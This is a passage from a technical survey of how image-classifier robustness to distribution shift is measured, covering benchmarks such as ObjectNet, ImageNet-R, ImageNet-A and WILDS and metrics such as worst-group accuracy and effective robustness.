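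Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40 to 45% lower than on ImageNet, but the three controls may not be the only reason. All the objects are movable and belong indoors, and workers held some kinds in their hands more often than others. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, noted that many of the scenes also contain several objects, and estimated that running the classifier on the isolated object recovers around 10 to 15% of the performance loss. A large drop remains, so Barbu and colleagues' main finding holds, but part of the drop comes from clutter, which they didn't set out to test.

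### Art, sketches and matching classes

ImageNet's original instructions specified photographs and excluded paintings and drawings. *The Many Faces of Robustness* introduces ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images in 200 classes, made up of the kinds of image those instructions excluded, including cartoons, embroidery, tattoos, toys and origami. The images came mainly from Flickr searches with terms such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers selected the images that showed the intended class, and graduate students then checked that each had only one correct label.

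The benchmark controls the medium only loosely. A plush lighthouse differs from a real one in texture, colour, proportions and background, and a low score doesn't show which of these differences caused the errors. The medium also influenced the choice of classes, because strawberries are easier to find in various styles than radiators are.

ImageNet-Sketch contains only sketch-like images. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, matched it to ImageNet's validation set in categories and size. AlexNet classifies about 56% of the ordinary validation images correctly, but *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports accuracies of only 10.3% and 12.0% on the sketches for two versions of AlexNet. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so scores on the two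 aren't independent evidence. It leaves out ImageNet-Sketch's mirrored duplicates, all-black images and "pirate ship" class, whose images were wrong.

Comparing clean and shifted error on different classes can mislead, as ImageNet-R shows. ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of ImageNet-R. Its clean error is 7.9% on the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-R uses, so its accuracy drops by 56 points. Its clean error over all 1,000 ImageNet classes is 23.9%, which would make the drop look like 40 points. The 200 classes are easier partly because they leave out hard distinctions, such as between Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

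The mismatch would be worse with ObjectNet, because an ImageNet classifier has no correct answer for 200 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. The 113 shared classes contain 18,574 images, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), so even a perfect ImageNet classifier would score 37% on the full set.

### Filtering by a network's errors

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from photographs that an existing network misclassifies. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and elsewhere, and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded an image if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 images for each type of mistake, so that a few common confusions wouldn't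 dominate. For dragonflies, the filter cut 81,413 images to 8,925, and the limit on repeated mistakes cut those to 1,452, from which they picked 80 by hand.

Selecting images by hand matters more here than in the other test sets, because a filter that keeps the images a network gets wrong also keeps mislabelled ones. If a user has tagged a wasp as a dragonfly, the correct prediction "wasp" counts as an error. Graduate students therefore memorised the classes and kept only clear images that showed a single class. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that these students would classify about 90% of the final 7,500 images correctly.

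The filter guarantees that the network fails on the selected images but doesn't select for a particular cause. Some images have misleading backgrounds, and others have unusual colours or shapes. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the other 20% stayed below 2%. The images apparently don't share one change that a network can learn from a few thousand examples.

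Because the filter removed every image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the scores of other networks are more informative. DenseNet-121 gets about 2% of the remaining images right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on clean images from the same classes. Networks of different designs therefore share many weaknesses.

A test set that keeps only the images one network gets wrong is unfair to that network. Suppose two networks each misclassify ten of the same 100 photographs, and six of the errors are shared. If a designer keeps only the ten that the first network got wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 40%, although both scored 90% on the full 100. The test leaves out the four photographs that only the second network misclassified. Filtering with the second network instead would reverse the scores.

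Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend when they plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against clean accuracy. Models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The slope is steep partly because clean accuracy on these classes is already around 90%. Only about ten points remain, so a model that went from zero to a perfect score on ImageNet-A over that range would gain ten points for each point of clean accuracy.

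In Taori and colleagues' data, test sets made without a filter showed the opposite pattern, with smaller accuracy drops at first and slow progress afterwards. Accuracy near zero at release is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark will stay hard. Models available at release fail because the designer chose images that one of them misclassifies, and a somewhat better model may classify many of those images correctly.

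Taori and colleagues point to the same pattern in SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense for language models that was also filtered this way. When SWAG was released, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, the language model BERT scored 86%.

### Neighbouring video frames

A short stretch of video provides many nearly identical, unedited pictures of one object. To build ImageNet-Vid-Robust, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, picked one random *anchor frame* from each video and took up to ten frames on either side. The videos show 30 broad classes, so they mapped ImageNet's narrower classes onto these, and any breed of dog counts as a dog.

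Adjacent frames can still look different if the camera or the object moves fast. Four trained reviewers therefore compared each neighbour with its anchor and checked that both showed the labelled class. They rejected pairs with significant motion, blur or change of background, and kept 1,109 of 1,314 anchors and 81% of the pairs. Label errors can be common in such material. In a companion set made from YouTube videos, reviewers added missing labels to 834 of the 2,030 anchors they kept.

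*Worst-frame accuracy* counts a video only if the classifier is right on every accepted frame. If $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ is the set of accepted frames within $k$ steps of anchor $a_i$, and $y_i$ is the label, then over $N$ videos

$$\text{worst-frame accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{b\in\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(b)=y_i\big]$$

Worst-frame accuracy has the same form as robust accuracy, but it takes the worst case over about 20 real frames instead of every perturbation within a budget. All of these frames can be checked, so the score is exact for them. ResNet-50 classifies 67.5% of the anchor frames correctly, but its worst-frame accuracy is only 52.5%.

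The human review reduced the drop only from 16.2 points to 14.6 for a larger network trained on video, so large changes between frames are unlikely to be the main cause. The metric's strictness explains more of the drop. Another research group had found a loss of only about 3% over a similar time span, and Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to that group's more lenient scoring.

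Worst-frame accuracy also depends on how many frames it includes. If a classifier were right on 97% of frames and its errors were independent, it would get all of 21 frames right only 53% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true effect is smaller. The time the frames span also varies, because the source videos run at 9 to 59 frames per second. Ten frames can last from about a sixth of a second to more than a second.

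### New hospitals, places and years

Developers often train a model on data from a few places and then use it in others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests this kind of change with ten datasets that record the source of each example. In one, a classifier learns to detect tumours in microscope images from some hospitals and is then tested on images from a different one. Another uses photographs from camera traps, which are motion-activated wildlife cameras, and tests the model on photographs from cameras that weren't in the training data. In a third, the model classifies land use in satellite images, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later.

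When a benchmark designer chooses a different hospital, the patients, tissue stains and scanning equipment change too. Earlier work suggests that the stains matter most. A new camera trap likewise brings different vegetation, lighting and animals. The storefront dataset in *The Many Faces of Robustness* does more to separate such factors. Its training photographs were taken in North America in 2019 with one type of camera, and each test set changes only the country, the year or the camera. Testing on photographs from France roughly doubled the error rate, while changing the year or the camera had much less effect.

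Koh and colleagues adapted existing datasets and their labels, so label quality varies by source. The poverty-mapping label, for example, is a wealth index from household surveys. No group relabelled all ten datasets the way graduate students checked ImageNet-R.

Koh and colleagues took unusual care over the clean comparison. If a model trained on European wheat fields does badly on North American ones, the reason may be that American wheat is denser and harder for any model to count. Matching the classes doesn't remove this difference in difficulty. Where they could, they kept the test images fixed and trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the test regions. On the satellite images, the second model had 48.6% accuracy in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for the ordinary model. Both were tested on images from the same regions and years, so the 16-point gap is good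 evidence that missing training data caused the errors.

For the hospitals, Koh and colleagues compared accuracy on new images from the training hospitals (93.2%) with accuracy on images from a new hospital (70.3%). Part of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

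When building WILDS, Koh and colleagues also left out real shifts that caused little or no drop in performance, such as some changes of location in driving images. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to improve training methods, but it means the average drop across WILDS overstates how much a typical change of place or time hurts a model.

### Matching the metric to the purpose

The same predictions can support quite different conclusions, depending on what the developer needs to know:

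| Metric | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the shifted set | Estimating overall performance in use | Can hide failures on small groups |
| Drop from clean accuracy | Estimating how much the shift costs a model | Can favour a model that was poor to begin with |
| Worst-frame accuracy | Systems that must be right at every moment | Depends on how many frames count |
| Worst-group accuracy | Systems that must work for everyone | Needs group labels and enough data per group |

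On ImageNet-R, the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted images can be misleading. An adversarially trained network misclassifies more of the shifted images than an ordinary ResNet-50 (68.6% against 63.9%). Its accuracy drops less (43.5 points against 56.0) only because it also misclassifies more of the clean images (25.1% against 7.9%). Effective robustness is meant to correct for such differences in clean accuracy.

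*Worst-group accuracy* divides the test set into groups and reports the lowest accuracy among them:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\;\mathbb{P}\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{group } g\big)$$

It can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a camera trap takes 900 photographs by day and 100 by night, and a developer replaces the old classifier with a new one:

| | Day (900) | Night (100) | Average | Worst group |
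|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 810 right (90%) | 80 right (80%) | 89.0% | 80% |
| New classifier | 864 right (96%) | 60 right (60%) | 92.4% | 60% |

The new classifier gets 54 more daytime photographs right than the old one, but 20 fewer night photographs. It has the higher average accuracy unless more than about 23% of the photographs are taken at night. For someone studying nocturnal animals, the old classifier is the better choice whatever the mix, because it is more accurate at night.

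Gaps on real data can be larger. On a WILDS dataset of online comments, a standard toxicity classifier has an average accuracy of 92.2% but an accuracy of 56.0% in the worst group. The groups are defined by whether a comment is toxic and which demographic identities it mentions. For product reviews, Koh and colleagues group the data by reviewer and report the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers instead of the minimum, because with so many reviewers the minimum would mostly reflect one person with few reviews and unusual opinions.

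### Conflicts among subgroup metrics

Raising worst-group accuracy can also make other scores worse. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher *adjusted accuracy*, which gives every group the same weight, but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct, such as the share of patients flagged as ill who really are ill.

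An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Among 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show a disease. One classifier flags 60 of these and 20 healthy ones. With diseased and healthy X-rays as the two groups, its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and its precision is 75% (60 of 80). A second classifier flags 90 of the diseased X-rays and 90 healthy ones. Worst-group accuracy rises to 90%, but precision falls to 50% (90 of 180). Average accuracy also falls, from 94% to 90%.

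Yang and colleagues call this trade-off fundamental. Their evidence is a correlation across models on representative datasets, which doesn't rule out a model that does well on both scores. The X-ray example suggests one reason for the trade-off: any change that makes a model more likely to predict a rare class will usually catch more true cases but also raise more false alarms. A hospital would have to decide how many false alarms it would accept to detect one more case, and it can't decide that from worst-group accuracy alone.

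The choice of metric also matters before the final test, because developers use a score on separate validation data to decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules on six datasets whose validation data had no group labels. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the best reached during training. On one set of chest X-rays, the gap was 30.9 points. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy left an average gap of 1.8 points and required only the ordinary class labels.

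## Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues use two hypothetical models to show why shifted accuracy alone is a poor measure of robustness. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on a clean test set to 75% on a shifted one, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model classifies slightly more of the shifted images correctly, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust, because a model with 90% clean accuracy would be expected to score above 76% on the shifted set.

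Judging the robustness of a model with 90% clean accuracy requires an estimate of how accurate it should be under the distribution shift. Ranking models by their drop in accuracy assumes that they should all lose the same number of points. Relative mCE, which subtracts clean error, makes much the same assumption. Effective robustness instead uses a baseline measured on ordinary models.

Suppose the shift halves an ordinary model's odds, the ratio of its right answers to its wrong ones. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7% accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% accuracy.

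| | First model | Second model | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 76% | Second |
| Drop from clean accuracy | 5 points | 14 points | First |
| Shifted accuracy expected from the baseline | 66.7% | 81.8% | |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 points | −5.8 points | First |

The ranking of these two models hardly depends on the exact baseline, because the first has higher effective robustness under any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% clean accuracy.

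For other pairs of models, the accuracy drop and effective robustness give opposite rankings. Suppose one model falls from 95% to 88%, a loss of 7 points, and another falls from 80% to 70%, a loss of 10. Under the same baseline, a typical model with 95% accuracy on the original images would score 90.5% on the shifted images, and one with 80% would score 66.7%. Effective robustness is therefore −2.5 points for the first model and +3.3 for the second.

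### Fitting the baseline

To measure a real baseline, Taori and colleagues took 78 standard ImageNet models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, with no robustness treatment and no extra training data. They plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its clean accuracy and fitted a straight line after rescaling both axes with the logit function, which is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

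If $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept of that line, the baseline $\beta$ and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model $f$ are

$$\beta(x)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b\big)\qquad\qquad \rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Halving the odds corresponds to $w=1$ and $b=-\ln 2$.

On ordinary axes, a straight line can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%. The step from 50% to 51% is also as long as the step from 98% to 99%, although the second step removes half of the remaining errors. On the logit scale, the first step is 0.04 long and the second is 0.70. Taori and colleagues chose this scale because it gave the best fit.

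The fit uses logits, but $\rho$ is in percentage points, so the same $\rho$ can represent different changes in odds at different accuracies. If a model keeps 60% of its odds of a correct answer under the shift, where ordinary models keep half, its effective robustness is 3.9 points at 80% clean accuracy and only 0.6 points at 98%.

A model with positive effective robustness can still lose a lot of accuracy under a distribution shift, because the baseline already includes the usual loss. On ImageNet-V2, one network trained on 300 million extra images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points: its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the 8.6 expected from the baseline.

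### Relative robustness

A method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the clean and shifted test sets. Under the halved-odds baseline, an ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy has 66.7% shifted accuracy. Suppose a robustness method changes these to 65% and 60%. An ordinary model with 65% clean accuracy would score only 48.1% on the shifted images, so effective robustness rises from zero to 11.9 points.

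Taori and colleagues therefore also compute *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns a model $f$ into $f'$:

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

In the example, $\tau$ is −6.7 points. The same pattern occurs in real models. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

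Taori and colleagues require both effective robustness $\rho$ and relative robustness $\tau$ to be positive. If only $\tau$ is positive, the method has made the model more accurate in general, which is useful, but any better classifier could do the same. Measuring relative robustness also requires a suitable baseline model. A new way of training ResNet-50 can be compared with a standard ResNet-50, but a completely new network design has no obvious baseline.

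### How well the line fits

An effective robustness score is only as reliable as the fitted line it is measured from. For Taori and colleagues' standard models, r-squared (the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for) was 1.00 on ImageNet-V2, 0.95 on ObjectNet and 0.95 on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust. It was 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, the companion set made from YouTube videos, probably because its categories match ImageNet's poorly. On ImageNet-A, where the trend bends at ResNet-50's clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line on each side of the bend.

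Models still scatter around the fitted line when r-squared rounds to 1.00. On ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues list an effective robustness of −0.9 points for Wide ResNet-101 and +1.0 for BN-Inception, both standard networks. A half-point gain from a new training method is therefore hard to tell from ordinary variation.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in other data, using more than 3,000 trained models. They scaled the axes with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logit. These are some of their fits:

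| Training data | Shifted test data | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Images from later years | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
| Camera-trap photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera-trap photographs only | New cameras | 0.536 |
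| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line as modern neural networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using anything from 1% to 80% of the training images moved a model along the line but not off it. This makes effective robustness informative, because it stays at zero under most of the changes developers make to improve a classifier.

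The linear pattern disappeared on the tumour images in WILDS. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from the new hospital. The scatter remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Without a linear trend, there is no sensible baseline for effective robustness, and a value calculated from a fitted line would mostly measure scatter.

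### Why there might be a line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which a line appears. Two equally common classes have their centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ in a space of many dimensions, and examples scatter around each centre with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers according to the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the classifier's clean accuracy satisfies

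$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

The shift changes the centre to $\alpha\mu+c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and the scatter to $\gamma\sigma$. Putting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}})+\frac{c}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

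In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the last term nearly vanishes, leaving a straight line with the same slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 84.1% clean accuracy scores 75.8% on the shifted data, and one with 97.7% scores 91.9%.

The last term also shows when to expect exceptions. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can choose $\Delta$ to point against it, so models with equal clean accuracy can have very different robust accuracies. A model can also land above the line if its pretraining data contains information about $\Delta$.

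The derivation also assumes that the shift enlarges the scatter by the same factor in every direction. Ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't do this to photographs, because it adds the same amount of variation in every direction, while photographs vary much more in some directions than in others. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images, and r-squared rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This result is good support for one prediction of a very simplified model, but it doesn't explain why fog, which also changes images unevenly, gives such a close linear fit.

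### When models learned from different data

A baseline fitted to ImageNet-trained models is a fair comparison for other models trained on ImageNet. Many newer classifiers learned from images and captions from the web. The best known is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by comparing it with the class names. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) measures the effective robustness of such models as their height above the ImageNet baseline, and CLIP's is high.

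Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found that this result depends on which clean test set is used. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the clean set, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when the clean set was drawn from YFCC.

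Two models with invented scores show how this can happen. Both score 60% on the shifted images:

| Model's training data | Clean ImageNet test | Clean web test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72% | 50% | 60% |
| Web images | 65% | 62% | 60% |

The web-trained model seems more robust when ImageNet is the clean test, because it reaches 60% from a lower starting accuracy. Using the web test instead makes the ImageNet-trained model seem more robust. In each case, the model seems more robust because it does worse on a clean test that doesn't match its training data.

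Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$:

$$\beta(x,y)=\mathrm{logit}^{-1}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b\big)$$

With a second clean test set, the baseline for predicting accuracy under shift is a plane instead of a line. It was fitted to models trained on ImageNet, on web data and on mixtures of the two. For LAION, another web collection, adding the second test set raised the fit's r-squared from 0.216 to 0.982 on ImageNet-R and from 0.281 to 0.937 on ImageNet-Sketch. The LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 5.96 points to zero.

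Part of this improvement is automatic, because a formula with an extra variable always fits the same models at least as well. Shi and colleagues also fitted the plane to the models they were judging, whereas Taori and colleagues used only standard models for their fit. But one extra variable can't account for such a large improvement across 107 models, and the plane also worked on models left out of the fit. For LAION-trained CLIP models that Shi and colleagues downloaded, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R.

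Some gains remained after the correction. WiSE-FT, which blends the weights of a pretrained model with those of a fine-tuned version, still had a gain of 10.2 points on ImageNet-Sketch when the pretraining data came from LAION. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this, because it isn't clear what counts as the training distribution of a blended model.

The method also requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it cannot be applied to models with private training data. The web collections have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues assigned them automatically by matching captions with class names, and some of these labels are presumably wrong.

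Someone choosing a classifier for sketches should still look at shifted accuracy, because the correction doesn't change how accurate the web-trained models are on sketches. The two-test baseline is for researchers who want to know whether a training method adds robustness beyond what any model would gain from the same data.

### Benchmarks that can't expose shortcuts

A good fit may be a reason to distrust a benchmark. *Spurious cues* are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes. Doctors insert these tubes after making the diagnosis, so the model could miss the condition in untreated patients.

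Relying on a spurious cue should raise clean accuracy and lower shifted accuracy. If models with higher clean accuracy consistently have higher shifted accuracy too, the shift apparently doesn't penalise the cue. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark with this pattern can't test whether models avoid spurious cues.

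They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on such cues. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* describes a condition of this kind, in which the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse in the shifted data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

A benchmark can still reward a shortcut if the shift weakens it only slightly. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels, and 95% of the animals in the clean data stand on their usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. A model that uses only the background scores 95%, and one that uses only the animal's shape scores 85% on any background. If 90% of the animals in the shifted data are on their usual background, the background model still scores higher, 90% to 85%. The ranking reverses only when that share falls below 85%. At 20%,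 the background model scores 20%, which makes its reliance on the shortcut obvious.

Salaudeen and colleagues examined leading datasets for this kind of testing, including some from the WILDS and DomainBed collections, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change which cues go with which labels. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) raise a similar doubt about question-answering models by comparing scores on unfamiliar datasets with shortcuts that researchers had already documented.

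The argument about what a benchmark can distinguish is convincing, but whether clean and shifted accuracy fall on a line depends on the models as well as the data. If every model tested relies on the background to the same extent, the two could still rise together on a test where that cue reverses. A more varied set of models might not follow the line, and Salaudeen and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues in which this happened on some real datasets.

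A dataset can lack a positive linear correlation between clean and shifted accuracy without being a good test of robustness. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A benchmark designer who selects datasets only because they lack a positive correlation may therefore pick noisy ones.

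### Subsets that run the other way

A dataset that follows the line as a whole may still contain many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with clean accuracy, and checked each subset on models not used to select it.

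On chest X-rays from a hospital system that wasn't in the training data, the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, it was −0.60. These are the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower in some of the other datasets:

| Dataset | Full shifted set | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
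| Tumour images, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Accuracy can fall on three quarters of a test set even as overall accuracy rises. Suppose that, between a weaker model and a stronger one, accuracy falls from 80% to 78% on 77% of the images and rises from 40% to 70% on the other 23%. Overall accuracy then rises from 70.8% to 76.2%. A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its size, so a correlation of −0.60 could mean that accuracy for most patients falls by half a point or by twenty.

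An optimiser that searches for negative correlations may find some that are unrelated to spurious cues. For instance, a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty doesn't explain the negative correlations in their subsets. That doesn't fully rule out label errors, which could easily account for the subset of 250 sketches but are a much less plausible explanation for the subset of 55,000 X-rays. The X-ray subset also made some medical sense, since the more accurate models did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

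A benchmark designer who wants to measure effective robustness and also test for spurious cues therefore needs separate test sets. Effective robustness needs a tight linear trend between models' ordinary and shifted accuracy as its baseline, while a test for spurious cues should make models depart from that trend. On the test set for spurious cues, the designer can report shifted accuracy directly, or worst-group accuracy if the groups separate images where the cue points to the right answer from those where it misleads.

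## Whether robustness to one shift carries over to another

In 2021, a large convolutional network called WideResNet-70-16 led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for L-infinity attacks, with a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.56% (Croce and colleagues). On RobustBench's table for synthetic corruptions, the same network ranked only 18th of 23 in August 2025, with an average accuracy of 82.82%. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its average accuracy was 33.6% against six attacks it wasn't trained on, including larger perturbations, spatial distortions and changes of colour.

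Some of the adversarially trained network's robustness seems to carry over to corruptions. An ordinary network comes last on the corruption table with 73.46%, 21.3 points below its clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained network loses only 9.4 points. The ordinary network is also smaller and had no extra training data, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. The same researchers trained another WideResNet-70-16 against L2 attacks, which does better, ranking 12th with 88.23%.

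Robustness to corruptions carries over very little to adversarial attacks. The top model in the corruption table, an ensemble of pruned networks, classifies 92.78% of corrupted images correctly, but its accuracy was 1.0% when Li and colleagues attacked it. Another network with a high score on corruptions had a robust accuracy of 0.1%. Programmed corruptions, like random noise, almost never change an image in the harmful directions that an attacker's search finds.

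Croce and colleagues compared many networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C and on two natural shifts. But these networks often had higher clean accuracy too, which could explain the pattern by itself.

### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

Taori and colleagues designed their study of 204 ImageNet models to control for clean accuracy. Besides ordinary networks, they included 86 models with a robustness treatment, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 trained on much more data. Their 213 test conditions covered seven natural shifts and many synthetic ones, including 38 types of corruption, images repainted in artistic styles, and PGD attacks.

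They computed effective robustness on the average of the corruptions and on ImageNet-V2. Across the models outside the ordinary group, the two correlated at only 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the loss of accuracy under PGD attacks. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

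A low correlation was likely here because effective robustness varies so little on ImageNet-V2. It ranges over only about three points in this comparison, compared with more than 20 on corruptions, and even ordinary networks differ by nearly two points on ImageNet-V2. Scatter of that size would weaken any correlation. The narrow range is therefore more informative than the coefficient. Some models gained well over ten points on corruptions, but none gained much more than two on newly collected photographs.

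Some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly than the average with shifts like ImageNet-V2, so they can help identify robust models. However, models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those shifts.

Taori and colleagues also found exceptions where robustness carried over. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. Video is the natural shift that most resembles an attack, since neighbouring frames differ only slightly and the score is based on the worst one. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would still be more accurate on these videos.

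ImageNet-R, a set of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, is another exception. A network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on it. One adversarially trained network with a built-in denoising step reached 22.7 points, and its relative robustness was also positive, at 5.7.

More training data helped on several natural shifts, but not reliably. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.2. Gains from extra data reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but the supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* notes that artistic renditions are common on Instagram. The Instagram training images may therefore have included pictures similar to those in the benchmark.

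### How another study found correlations above 0.8

Laugros and colleagues, whose method for choosing corruptions depends on such correlations, got a very different result on some of the same data. In their tests, the correlation between robustness on ImageNet-C and robustness on another benchmark was 0.857 for ImageNet-V2, 0.807 for ObjectNet and 0.565 for ImageNet-R.

They measured robustness as the plain drop in accuracy, clean minus shifted. More accurate classifiers tend to lose fewer points under any shift, so two drops can correlate strongly even if no model has any special robustness. Suppose that one shift halves every classifier's odds of a right answer and a harsher one cuts them to a quarter:

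| Clean accuracy | Drop when the odds halve | Drop when the odds fall to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17.1 points | 32.7 points |
| 70% | 16.2 points | 33.2 points |
| 80% | 13.3 points | 30.0 points |
| 90% | 8.2 points | 20.8 points |

The two columns of drops correlate at 0.98. But all four classifiers follow the baseline exactly, so their effective robustness is zero on both shifts and has no variation to correlate.

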